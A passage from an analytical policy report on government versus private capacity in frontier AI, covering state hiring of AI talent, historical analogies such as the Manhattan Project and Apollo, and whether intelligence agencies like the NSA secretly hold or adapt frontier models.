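Pay can't be the whole explanation, because the two institutes offer similar salaries and only one has grown large. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than companies. The institute's job advertisements offer benefits that are hard to find elsewhere, including early access to several developers' unreleased models and research without product deadlines. Advertisements put an employer in its best light, but a company researcher normally sees only one company's unreleased models.

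CAISSI has also attracted excellent people. Paul Christiano, who had led model alignment work at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer. CAISSI's small size therefore seems to be due more to a lack of funded posts than to a lack of willing applicants.

Hiring speed also matters. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that people in this field expect to start work about a week after applying, which was a problem for the British institute. The commission, which enforces fair and open competition for government jobs, let the institute make some appointments without that process. It set conditions on the type of role and the interviews, monitored the results, then raised the number of exceptions the institute could use.

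Eligibility rules also limit whom governments can hire. CAISI accepts only US citizens, which excludes at least half of new computer science PhDs from US universities. In 2025 foreign students earned at least half of these doctorates, or 64% of those whose residency the departments knew. Britain's rules are looser. The AI Security Institute may be able to hire people of any nationality, though its programme manager post requires a security clearance that normally takes five years of UK residence. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, required eligibility for the stricter "Developed Vetting" clearance in its June post.

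Companies face no such rule for most jobs, but they depend on immigration. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. If the decline continues, it will hurt American companies and universities more directly than the government, which couldn't have hired most of those people.

Access to compute probably draws researchers to companies, as pay does. A researcher who wants to test an idea on a frontier-sized model has to work somewhere with enough chips. At the end of 2025, the half of OpenAI's compute used for research came to about 220 H100 equivalents for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, slightly more than the 200-chip clusters that whole university departments may share.

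### China

Chinese state laboratories and universities have trained many of the people who now lead the country's private AI companies. The clearest case is the team that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a public body, assembled to build Wu Dao, a large model it announced in 2021. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, co-founded the company now known as Z.ai. Yang Zhilin, who also worked on Wu Dao, later founded Moonshot.

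China seems to have no equivalent of the Taulbee Survey to show how common this is. The best evidence on a single company comes from Zegart and Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who in 2025 traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. China's leading universities are public, so the state paid for much of these researchers' education, but it doesn't employ them.

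Governments can restrict researchers' travel. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. According to other reports that month, some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. The United States has no comparable limit on its own citizens at AI companies. Travel limits keep researchers in the country but don't move them into state laboratories, and they might encourage the best ones to settle abroad early. Many already do. The Carnegie Endowment tracked leading Chinese researchers who had worked in the United States in 2019 and found that almost nine in ten were still there in 2025.

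### Borrowing talent

A government that can't match companies' pay may still be able to borrow their staff temporarily or pay contractors. UK appointments to the AI Security Institute often work like loans. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025), for instance, lists a head of testing on a 24-month term. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce in which American agencies pool their own experts for national security testing, and CAISI has invited guest researchers and nonprofit organisations to work with it. The Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers in 2025, and company engineers have reportedly worked inside the National Security Agency.

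People from frontier developers face larger obstacles than academics. The main American scheme for temporary exchanges, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, covers universities, state and local governments and some nonprofit organisations, but not companies. US law also generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a researcher on leave from OpenAI who kept OpenAI shares would probably need a waiver to evaluate models from OpenAI or its competitors. Selling the shares to take a two-year government job is a lot to ask of someone who has most of their wealth in them. IFP calls temporary assignments "piecemeal" and thinks they wouldn't be enough even for the smaller of its two proposed versions of CAISSI, which would cost $26 million a year.

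Whether borrowing works depends mostly on how many people the task needs. With 100 technical staff on two-year terms, the British institute would have to replace about 50 a year, which seems manageable. A government that wanted to train frontier models with 1,000 researchers on the same terms would have to find 500 a year, more than all the new AI PhDs who took jobs in the three sectors in 2024. DeepSeek's example suggests a much smaller team can get close to the frontier. But a team of 200 on two-year terms would still need 100 replacements a year, and each group that left would take much of the team's knowledge of its training system with it. Using contractors avoids the turnover, but the expertise then belongs to another company.

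So secondments look like a good way to test and understand other people's models and a poor way to build them.

### When AI does some of the research

These researcher counts are becoming a weaker guide to research output, because AI agents now do a growing share of the coding and experiments at frontier developers. The AI Security Institute's August advertisement describes frontier models that can work independently for days with increasing reliability, and the institute wants applicants who are willing to use coding agents in their own work.

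AI agents should in principle help governments most, because they require no visas or equity. An institute with 40 employees and enough agents might do the work of several hundred people, and it could pay for the agents from its procurement budget without negotiating over pay scales.

AI agents run on chips, and governments are further behind companies on chips than on salaries. IFP's larger proposal for CAISI, at $84 million a year, sets compute at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or a little under $6 million. In 2025 Anthropic spent that much roughly every 12 hours on compute for developing its models. If research comes to depend more on agents and less on people, governments' share of research capacity will move closer to their share of compute, which is smaller than Britain's success in hiring would suggest.

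Expert researchers probably still matter for choosing which experiments to run and noticing when a result is wrong. An agency needs some of them even if it buys everything else, because someone has to judge whether a company's account of its own model is true. For this, 30 experts are far better than none, and going from none to 30 may help a government more than going from 30 to 300.

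## The government share of earlier strategic technologies

The dominance of private companies in AI would have seemed strange in the 1960s. In 1964 the US federal government paid for 66.8% of the country's research and development (R&D) and businesses paid for 30.8%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding and Performance* (2022). By 2020 the federal share was 19.5%. In 2024 it was 18.7%, or $148 billion out of $792 billion in 2017 dollars, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). (NCSES is the National Science Foundation's statistics office. Its 2024 figures depend partly on what companies expected to spend.)

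Companies fund a larger share of AI research than of R&D in general. NCSES found that American businesses spent $65 billion on AI R&D in 2023. The federal government spent around $3 billion a year on non-defence AI research. Even if defence research doubled the federal figure, the government would have paid for less than 9% of the total. The long decline in the federal share of R&D can therefore explain only part of the companies' lead in AI.

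### Who paid and who did the work

The federal share of R&D funding fell because businesses increased their spending much faster than the government did. After inflation, the government spent nearly twice as much on R&D in 2024 as in 1964, but the economy grew faster. Federal funding fell from a peak of 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024, while business funding rose from less than 1% in the 1960s to 2.54%. The federal share of R&D funding rose temporarily, from 25.1% in 2000 to 31.1% in 2010, before it fell again.

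The NCSES series starts in 1953, too late to show the effect of the Second World War. Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline* quotes an estimate by Gruber and Johnson that federal R&D funding rose twentyfold between 1940 and 1964. Defence's share of that funding fell from 85% in 1955 to 55% in 1964, according to NCSES's *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant*, so civilian programmes, above all the race to the Moon, accounted for much of the 1964 peak.

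Companies did most of the work even when the government was paying for it. In 1964 they carried out $44.6 billion of the $78.4 billion of R&D that the government funded, in 2017 dollars, according to NCSES. They also spent about $36.2 billion of their own. If they did all of that research themselves, their share of the work was:

$$\frac{44.6 + 36.2}{117.4} \approx 69\%$$

Companies performed 77% of American R&D in 2024. That share has changed much less in 60 years than the share of R&D they pay for.

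The federal government paid companies for $28.3 billion of R&D in 2024, over a third less than in 1964 after inflation, while its funding of university research grew more than sevenfold. The drop in company funding probably matters more for government control than the overall federal share of R&D does. A company working under a federal research contract has to build what the government asked for, and the government can negotiate for the patents, whereas a company spending its own money can choose its goals and keep what it makes.

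The government remains the largest funder of basic research, which has no particular application in mind. But its share of the funding fell from 58% in 2000 to 40% in 2024, while the business share rose from 19% to 34%, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026).

### The Manhattan Project's contractors

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, relied heavily on private companies but left the government in full control. It cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, about 15 times the original estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Most of the money went to factories, and only about 4% went to the laboratory at Los Alamos. By the end of 1945 the project had spent $1.19 billion at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched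 uranium, and $390 million at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

Companies designed, built and ran these plants. Kellex, an offshoot of the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg, designed the K-25 enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, and Union Carbide operated it. DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran Hanford. It was very reluctant to take on such a speculative job, and its president agreed only after a call from President Roosevelt, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014). Critics had called DuPont a war profiteer for selling gunpowder in the First World War. To avoid a repeat, it insisted on a fee of one dollar and on giving all the patents to the government.

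The government supplied the money and the land, and it owned the plants. In early 1943 it told about 1,500 people living around Hanford that it had acquired their land under its war powers, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. After the war, Congress banned private ownership of the materials that fuel nuclear bombs. General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford in 1946, and the government kept ownership of the plant. The Department of Energy still owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory and has a contractor run it.

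An AI developer hired on DuPont's terms would train models in a government data centre, and the government would own the weights instead of buying access to them. A leading developer seems very unlikely to accept those terms voluntarily. DuPont had no commercial market for plutonium and could return to a profitable business in nylon and other chemicals, whereas frontier models are the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic.

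### Six earlier technologies and AI

The table compares AI with six earlier projects and technologies. The integrated circuit put many transistors on one chip. ARPANET was the Defense Department network that grew into the internet. The Human Genome Project sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, in competition with the company Celera, which the table lists separately. The entry for reusable rockets refers to SpaceX's Falcon 9, whose first stage lands after launch and flies again.

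| Case | Who paid | Who did the work | Who owned the result | First customer | Peak year, today's dollars | Peak year, share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US government | Companies and universities | US government | US Army | About $14 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo | US government | NASA and aerospace companies | US government | NASA | $23–36 billion | 0.4% |
| Early integrated circuits | Mostly companies | Texas Instruments, Fairchild and others | The companies | Air Force and NASA | Under $1 billion (government purchases) | About 0.01% |
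| ARPANET | Defense Department | A contractor and universities | US government | Researchers with defence funding | Tens of millions | Under 0.001% |
| Human Genome Project | US government, a British charity and others | Universities and public laboratories | Nobody, as the data were public | Scientists | About $0.7 billion (US government only) | About 0.004% |
| Celera | Investors | Celera | Celera | Drug companies and universities | Under $0.6 billion in total | Under 0.003% |
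| Reusable rockets | SpaceX, with NASA money for the original rocket | SpaceX | SpaceX | NASA and satellite companies | About $1.3 billion in total | Under 0.01% |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Companies and their investors | Companies | Companies | Businesses and consumers | Up to $800 billion | 1.2–2.5% |

The dollar figures are rough conversions, and Apollo's depends heavily on the choice of price index, though the GDP shares do not. The Congressional Research Service puts the programme's total cost at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, or a little under $150 billion today. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $309 billion in 2025 dollars, partly because it counts more spending and partly because it uses a price index for aerospace projects, whose costs have risen faster than general prices.

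The government's role varied a lot between technologies. With integrated circuits, companies made the key inventions, and the government contributed mainly by buying the chips when they were too expensive for almost anyone else. By the usual estimates, it bought the entire American output in 1962, largely for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft's computer. By 1968 the average price had fallen from about $50 to a little over $2, and the government bought just over a third of output.

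AI differs from all the earlier cases because private companies funded the work, did it, own the results and sold them first to private customers. Celera comes closest, but it drew on the public project's data and had a much smaller budget than its public rival. SpaceX had government money and a government customer early on. AI developers also sell to governments, but not much by comparison. The Defense Department's 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were worth at most about 0.4% of the two companies' combined annualised revenue in August 2026. The true government share is higher because other agencies also buy AI, often through cloud companies, but it would have to be many times 0.4% for the government to be the main customer.

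### Capital spending as a share of the economy

Estimates of AI's share of the American economy depend on how much capital spending counts as AI. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure at over $800 billion in 2026. American GDP is about $32 trillion, so this is about 2.5% of GDP. It overstates AI investment in the United States because it includes foreign data centres and Amazon's warehouses.

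Klein's data support a more cautious estimate. American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. (The match with the hyperscalers' figure is a coincidence.) If AI explains the whole increase, AI spending is about 1.2% of GDP, three times the peak share for the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

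The comparison still isn't exact. The figures for the two government programmes include salaries and other running costs, while capital expenditure excludes them. Adding AI developers' research salaries would widen the gap a little. Companies also use the new chips to select advertisements and run ordinary cloud software, which have no equivalent in a bomb project, so excluding that spending would narrow the gap.

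Comparing total dollar costs makes the gap between AI and the Manhattan Project look larger than it is. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* cites a Reuters figure of nearly $1.6 trillion invested in AI since 2013, compared with $36 billion in today's money for the Manhattan Project. But the American economy was far smaller in 1945, so $36 billion was a heavier burden then than it would be now.

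Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American AI buildout to average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger share than the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecoms booms reached. These booms are in some ways a better comparison than the atomic bomb. Private investors paid for most of the railways and the electricity grid, often with public land or guaranteed local monopolies, and governments regulated them afterwards. AI's private funding is therefore normal for infrastructure but unusual for weapons and space programmes, and its size is unusual compared with either.

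### The argument over the Manhattan Project analogy

American officials have compared AI development to the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such comparisons are misdirecting policy. One of her examples concerns who makes the decisions. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, while the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that could eventually help others do great harm. Gibbons thinks the comparison is helpful where it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

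*Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) objects that the Manhattan Project analogy ignores financing. Tooze describes today's technology race as "fuelled by trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" and relays a colleague's point that cancelling the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. Cancelling or taking over the AI buildout might well cause one. The Manhattan Project's only real investor was the government, which could stop whenever it liked. Van Nieuwerburgh describes an AI buildout that increasingly depends on leases, joint ventures and private credit, so many lenders would lose money if it stopped, which gives today's government a reason for caution that Roosevelt didn't have.

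The Congressional Research Service made a related criticism in 2009, when politicians wanted a Manhattan Project for energy. It noted that the bomb and Moon programmes each had a single concrete goal and a government customer, whereas energy technology has several goals, some conflicting, and has to sell on the open market. The government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology R&D over 35 years, more than it spent on Apollo, and most people consider the results less successful. AI looks more like energy than like the bomb on both points. A government could set a narrow goal for an AI project, such as a system that defends military networks, but it would be building one application of AI instead of competing for the general lead.

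Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* defined such a project as one that the US government starts, that consolidates private resources such as compute, and that brings total investment in compute to a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan or Apollo peak. Private companies have now passed that level of investment without the government starting a project or consolidating their resources. A government programme at 0.4% of GDP would cost about $130 billion a year, which is more than 50 times the Genesis Mission's maximum spending but only a sixth of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. Consolidating private resources would matter much more than the new money.

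*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, an online essay, points out that most technologies with military uses stayed in private hands, with the state as a customer. A reader replied that aerospace, electricity and the internet had no single hard step that a government needed to guard, whereas AI has one in training the model, and an adversary who stole the weights would gain most of the model's value. The reply seems right about theft, but it is weaker as a comparison with enriching uranium, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, while fissile material did not become publicly available within months of the United States first making it.

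Some defenders of public research think the usual story gives companies too much credit. The US Navy funded the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s. Military purchases helped make integrated circuits cheap, and defence-funded research at Stanford led to CUDA, the software that let scientists program Nvidia's graphics chips. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lesson of the bomb is to invest in talent and fund research steadily, and that China is following it. This history is a good case for funding universities, but it doesn't give the government any control over current models. Researchers mostly published their results, and since 1980 American law has let universities keep patents on government-funded research, whereas DuPont's Manhattan Project contract gave the patents to the government.

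### How a state could regain the lead

In none of these cases did a government lose its lead to companies and then win it back, so they give only partial guidance.

The Manhattan Project suggests that a state can control a technology completely if it owns the facilities, even when companies do all the work. The project had the advantage of starting before a private industry existed. A government that wanted the same control over AI would have to buy or seize an industry that already has hundreds of millions of users.

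Apollo shows that a rich government can get far ahead quickly by spending enough on a clear goal. But spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and NASA wrote in its 1973 budget proposal that "FY 1974 funding is not required". Keeping a lead in AI has no comparable endpoint at which the government could stop paying. Political will also varies. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that NASA will have spent about $105 billion on its current Moon programme by the first landing, compared with $290 billion for Apollo.

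Integrated circuits are the example in which a state shaped an industry at the lowest cost. Early government orders gave manufacturers a reason to improve their chips before businesses wanted them. This works best when the government is one of the first customers, which is no longer possible for general-purpose AI models. It could still work for products that few other customers want yet, such as chips that let an inspector verify what they have computed.

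ARPANET cost very little, and the government was able to have it built because companies weren't interested. AT&T, the telephone company, reportedly turned down an offer to take it over in the early 1970s. The government got a say in the technical standards, which lasted much longer than its ownership. In 1995 it handed the internet's main American network to commercial carriers. A public body might have a similar influence on how AI models are tested, though it would give up most of the commercial rewards.

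The Human Genome Project is the closest example of a public team holding off a private rival. After Celera started in 1998 and promised to finish years earlier at about a tenth of the cost, the public laboratories brought forward their deadlines, and the two sides announced draft sequences together in June 2000. The public project also released its data daily, which limited what Celera could charge for. Coral's *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* recommends the project as a better model for AI than nuclear weapons. It probably is a better model for openness, but the public side had roughly nine times Celera's money, while in AI the companies have by far the larger budgets. Celera also used the public data in its own sequence, and AI companies would likewise benefit from an open public AI model.

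Of these technologies, reusable rockets are the most relevant to current American policy on AI. After the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, the United States had no way to launch its own astronauts and bought seats from Russia. NASA paid companies to develop new spacecraft, which the companies would own, and in 2020 SpaceX began carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. This probably cost the government much less than building its own vehicle, but it also made the government dependent on SpaceX. In June 2025, during an argument with President Trump, Elon Musk said that SpaceX would decommission the spacecraft, and withdrew the threat within hours.

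## Whether defence and intelligence agencies hold undisclosed frontier AI

Companies are far ahead of governments in publicly known compute, models and researchers, but public data wouldn't show a secret programme. People who think one exists usually suspect the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. An agency might have secretly trained a frontier model from scratch, adapted a company's model with secret data, or found ways of using company models that nobody else can match. There is strong evidence against secret training from scratch. Agencies almost certainly adapt company models to some extent, and their data and legal powers let them use models in ways that companies can't.

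### The case for a secret lead

The US government can hide a lot of spending. It publishes only two intelligence totals a year and keeps almost everything below them secret. The Military Intelligence Program got $30.9 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Newsroom America, and the White House asked for $81.9 billion for the larger National Intelligence Program, for a total of about $113 billion. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, operated for three decades before the government officially acknowledged it in 1992.

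Agencies also have data that no company has, including decades of intercepted messages and reports from human sources. But the most persuasive argument is that agencies held secret leads in cryptography for years. In 1970 James Ellis, at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. American academics published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, and these became the basis of security on the internet. GCHQ didn't disclose its staff's earlier discoveries until 1997.

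The NSA had a longer lead with differential cryptanalysis. An attacker using this technique encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a known way, then studies how the differences carry through to the output, which gradually reveals the key. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it around 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a cryptographer at IBM, disclosed that IBM's team had known about it in 1974, about 16 years before it was published, while designing the cipher that became the US standard. The NSA knew about it too, and IBM kept it secret after discussions with the agency.

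Later leads seem to have been shorter, probably because more academics had entered the field. In 1995 the NSA changed a hash function (an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file) it had issued in 1993, and barely explained why. French researchers published an attack on the original version in 1998.

So agencies can keep an important idea secret for a long time. An agency could plausibly know a better way to train AI models than the companies do. But GCHQ's discovery took three people and very little equipment, whereas a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, and even a better training method would need large experiments to confirm that it worked at full scale. (GCHQ made little use of its own discovery, partly because the computers of the time were too slow.)

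### What a secret frontier cluster would need

Amazon's New Carlisle campus had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and the largest sites double in computing power about every seven months, so by late 2026 a secret programme would need at least a million H100e in one place to keep up. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply that 1.9 gigawatts could run about 2.3 million H100e of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so the power requirement is:

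$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1.9\text{ GW}}{2{,}300{,}000} \approx 0.83\text{ GW}$$

That is roughly what 700,000 American homes use. The hardware in xAI's Colossus cost about $35,000 per H100e. Newer chips are cheaper for the same computing power, so a million H100e would probably cost $25 billion to $35 billion. The table compares this with two NSA sites, based on press reports of their power and cost and on the generous assumption that the NSA filled both with GB200s and used the sites for nothing else.

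| Site | Power | H100e it could run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret frontier cluster, late 2026 | 830 MW | 1,000,000 | $25–35 billion |
| NSA data centre, Utah | 65 MW | About 78,000 | About $1.5 billion |
| NSA computing centre, Fort Meade, Maryland | 60 MW | About 72,000 | About $0.9 billion |

The cluster would take 22% to 31% of one year's published intelligence budget, or half that share each year if the government spread the cost over two years. It would cost more than twice the $10.8 billion that the NSA requested for 2013, the last year for which a detailed breakdown leaked. The United States could afford this, but only by cutting a lot of other intelligence work or by getting extra money from Congress.

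Power use and construction are harder to hide than spending. A utility would have to plan for a customer of that size. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of companies' data centres partly from building permits and from satellite images that show the cooling equipment. It has done this even for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The government could classify the permits, but it couldn't easily disguise the building.

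Chip sales figures don't rule out a defence or intelligence agency secretly holding a million H100 equivalents (H100e). Owners outside China other than the hyperscalers and xAI had about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the agency's chips could in principle be among them. They could also be counted in a cloud company's total, but then many people at Nvidia, the cloud company and the utility would have to keep the secret while every large buyer is competing for the same chips.

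Staffing is probably a weaker limit too. DeepSeek's papers list only about 200 researchers, and tens of thousands of people already work at the Fort Meade compound. But the agency would struggle to hire people who have already trained a frontier model. Government pay would put most of them off, and their colleagues would notice if a few dozen left for unnamed jobs.

None of this rules out a smaller secret model. The 150,000 H100e in the last two rows of the table could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about 14 weeks, on the same assumptions that gave ten weeks for Colossus. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so a model of that size would be well over a year behind.

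Power may become less of a constraint. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on cloud regions for the US government and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, which could run GB200s equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. Amazon will spread this capacity over several years and classification levels, but by the end of the decade a calculation based on power may no longer rule much out.

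### What officials and companies disclosed in 2026

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request because officials feared that a chip shortage was making the spy agencies fall behind, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The CIA and the NSA could not use or test the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (the GB200s of the calculation above). The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for data centres with the power and liquid cooling that these chips need.

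The agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud, in data centres separate from its commercial ones and not connected to the internet. Amazon can't quickly convert a commercial data centre for this work, so the agencies faced a long wait even if the money came immediately. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, and the administration was moving $800 million from other programmes to get some capacity sooner.

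If all $9 billion went on chips and the equipment around them, it would buy between 260,000 and 360,000 H100e at the prices used above. Anthropic had about 1.2 million at the end of 2025. An agency that secretly had a million H100e would have little need to request this money.

Intelligence agencies divide up their secrets, so most officials, possibly including those who spoke to reporters, wouldn't know about a secret programme. But the White House approved the request and would presumably have known about the largest computing project in the government's history. If the leak was a cover story, it would have to fit everything else that officials and companies disclosed during the year.

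The NSA, for example, uses Anthropic's Mythos. Although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the agency to keep using the model to work around the chip shortage, since Mythos can also run on older chips. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government machines or receiving a model for security tests. In each case, the agency depends on models that companies have trained.

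A test of the government's own defences is also evidence against a secret government model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quoted Senator Mark Warner, who told a hearing in June that Mythos had broken into almost all of the classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". He was citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The NSA is responsible for the security of such systems, so it would have had a strong reason to use any equally capable tool on them first. Warner's account is second-hand, and an agency might hold back its best tool to avoid exposing it, but leaving nearly all its own networks open to attack would be a large risk to take for that secrecy.

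The most surprising disclosures came from cryptography, the field with the best precedents for a secret government lead. In July, a Mythos preview model helped Anthropic researchers find new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes both attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that did affect some cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). According to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had told the government.

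In this case, the companies informed the NSA. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the disclosures alarmed the agency and that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did.

The alarm doesn't prove that the weaknesses were new to the NSA. An agency that already knew of them would also want others to stop looking, as the NSA did with IBM in the 1970s. Even if the NSA had known of them for years, it could have found them without a frontier model. The episode also suggests that mathematical secrets now last less time. IBM and the NSA kept theirs for about 16 years, while this one lasted from the summer until December.

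The chance that an American agency has secretly trained a model as good as the companies' best seems to be about one in fifty at most. The agencies have surely trained smaller, specialised models, since Kosiba said the NSA has used AI in various forms for decades.

### Adapting company models with secret data

An agency can get much of the benefit of its secret data without training a model on it. In the usual arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a secure library for documents relevant to an analyst's question. It passes them to a company's model, which uses them to write an answer, and the system can then delete the exchange. The model's weights never change. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) explains why agencies like this method. They give each analyst only the secrets they need, and an assistant trained on all of an agency's secrets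 might reveal the names of agents in China to someone who works on Iraq. If the library holds only documents about Iraq, the assistant has no other secrets to reveal.

Training a model on secret data could give better results than having it read a few documents at a time, because it would learn patterns from the whole archive. In spring 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let companies train versions of their models on classified data, and critics objected immediately. By September the department had begun to deploy "military-tuned frontier AI models", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

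A developer can produce a "military-tuned" model without teaching it any secrets, by using ordinary data to train it to use military vocabulary or to stop refusing requests about weapons. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found from records obtained through a lawsuit that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A model that refuses less can be more useful to a soldier than the public version without being more capable.

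The NSA seems to have gone further than the rest of the military. About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency in June to help it use and customise Mythos for specialised purposes, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, which relayed a Financial Times story. It is unclear whether the engineers were changing the model's weights or only building software around it.

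American agencies have therefore almost certainly adapted company models in some way. It is plausible that they have trained a frontier model on a large amount of classified data, and perhaps a little more likely than not by December 2026, given the plans and the need for suitable chips on classified networks. Such a model could be better than anything public at reading intercepted messages or identifying equipment in satellite images. It would probably be no better than public models at general reasoning, because a company would already have done nearly all of its training.

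Adapting a model also ties an agency to it. When the Pentagon moved its classified work off Anthropic's models, any tuning of Claude's weights became useless to it. A new version of a model usually makes old tuning obsolete too. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reports that Cyber Command, which got its first dedicated AI funding in 2026, is building systems that let its operators switch between models from any supplier, possibly even a Chinese open-weight one. This makes it easier to replace a supplier and gives the command less reason to tune any single model heavily.

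### Using company models in ways nobody else can

Spy agencies may have their clearest lead in how they use company models. A company can't lawfully use its own model to collect foreign governments' messages or break into their networks. In September the NSA's cybersecurity chief said that AI would help analysts do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The Financial Times story described the NSA using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. In August the New York Times described a more cautious use, in which the agency was experimenting with the model to test American military networks and judge how well it could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

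These accounts overlap, and the difference between them matters less than it seems because the same skill at finding flaws serves both attack and defence. Agencies also have unusual insight into upcoming models. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines companies' unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. This access may let the NSA compare competing companies' models, as Britain's AI Security Institute can.

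Agencies therefore very likely do some things with AI that nobody outside government can do, but how much better their results are is unknown. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) concluded from federal contracts in May that the government was still experimenting with AI, although its data can't cover secret contracts. Kosiba said that staff would always have to check the models' output for compliance with the law, which limits how much of the work the agency can automate.

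The NSA can also lose these uses abruptly. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 during a dispute over export controls (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The agency would have avoided this interruption if it had a secret model of its own.

### China's military

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes no AI budget, and outsiders learn about its models mainly from procurement notices, patents and research papers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and research institutes were among the biggest contract winners, but the PLA also bought from many smaller private companies and civilian universities.

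The general-purpose models named in the notices usually belong to companies. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek and only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model. In 2024 researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a chatbot called ChatBIT, which they had built from the American company Meta's open-weight Llama model and about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They used a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters, which was small even then.

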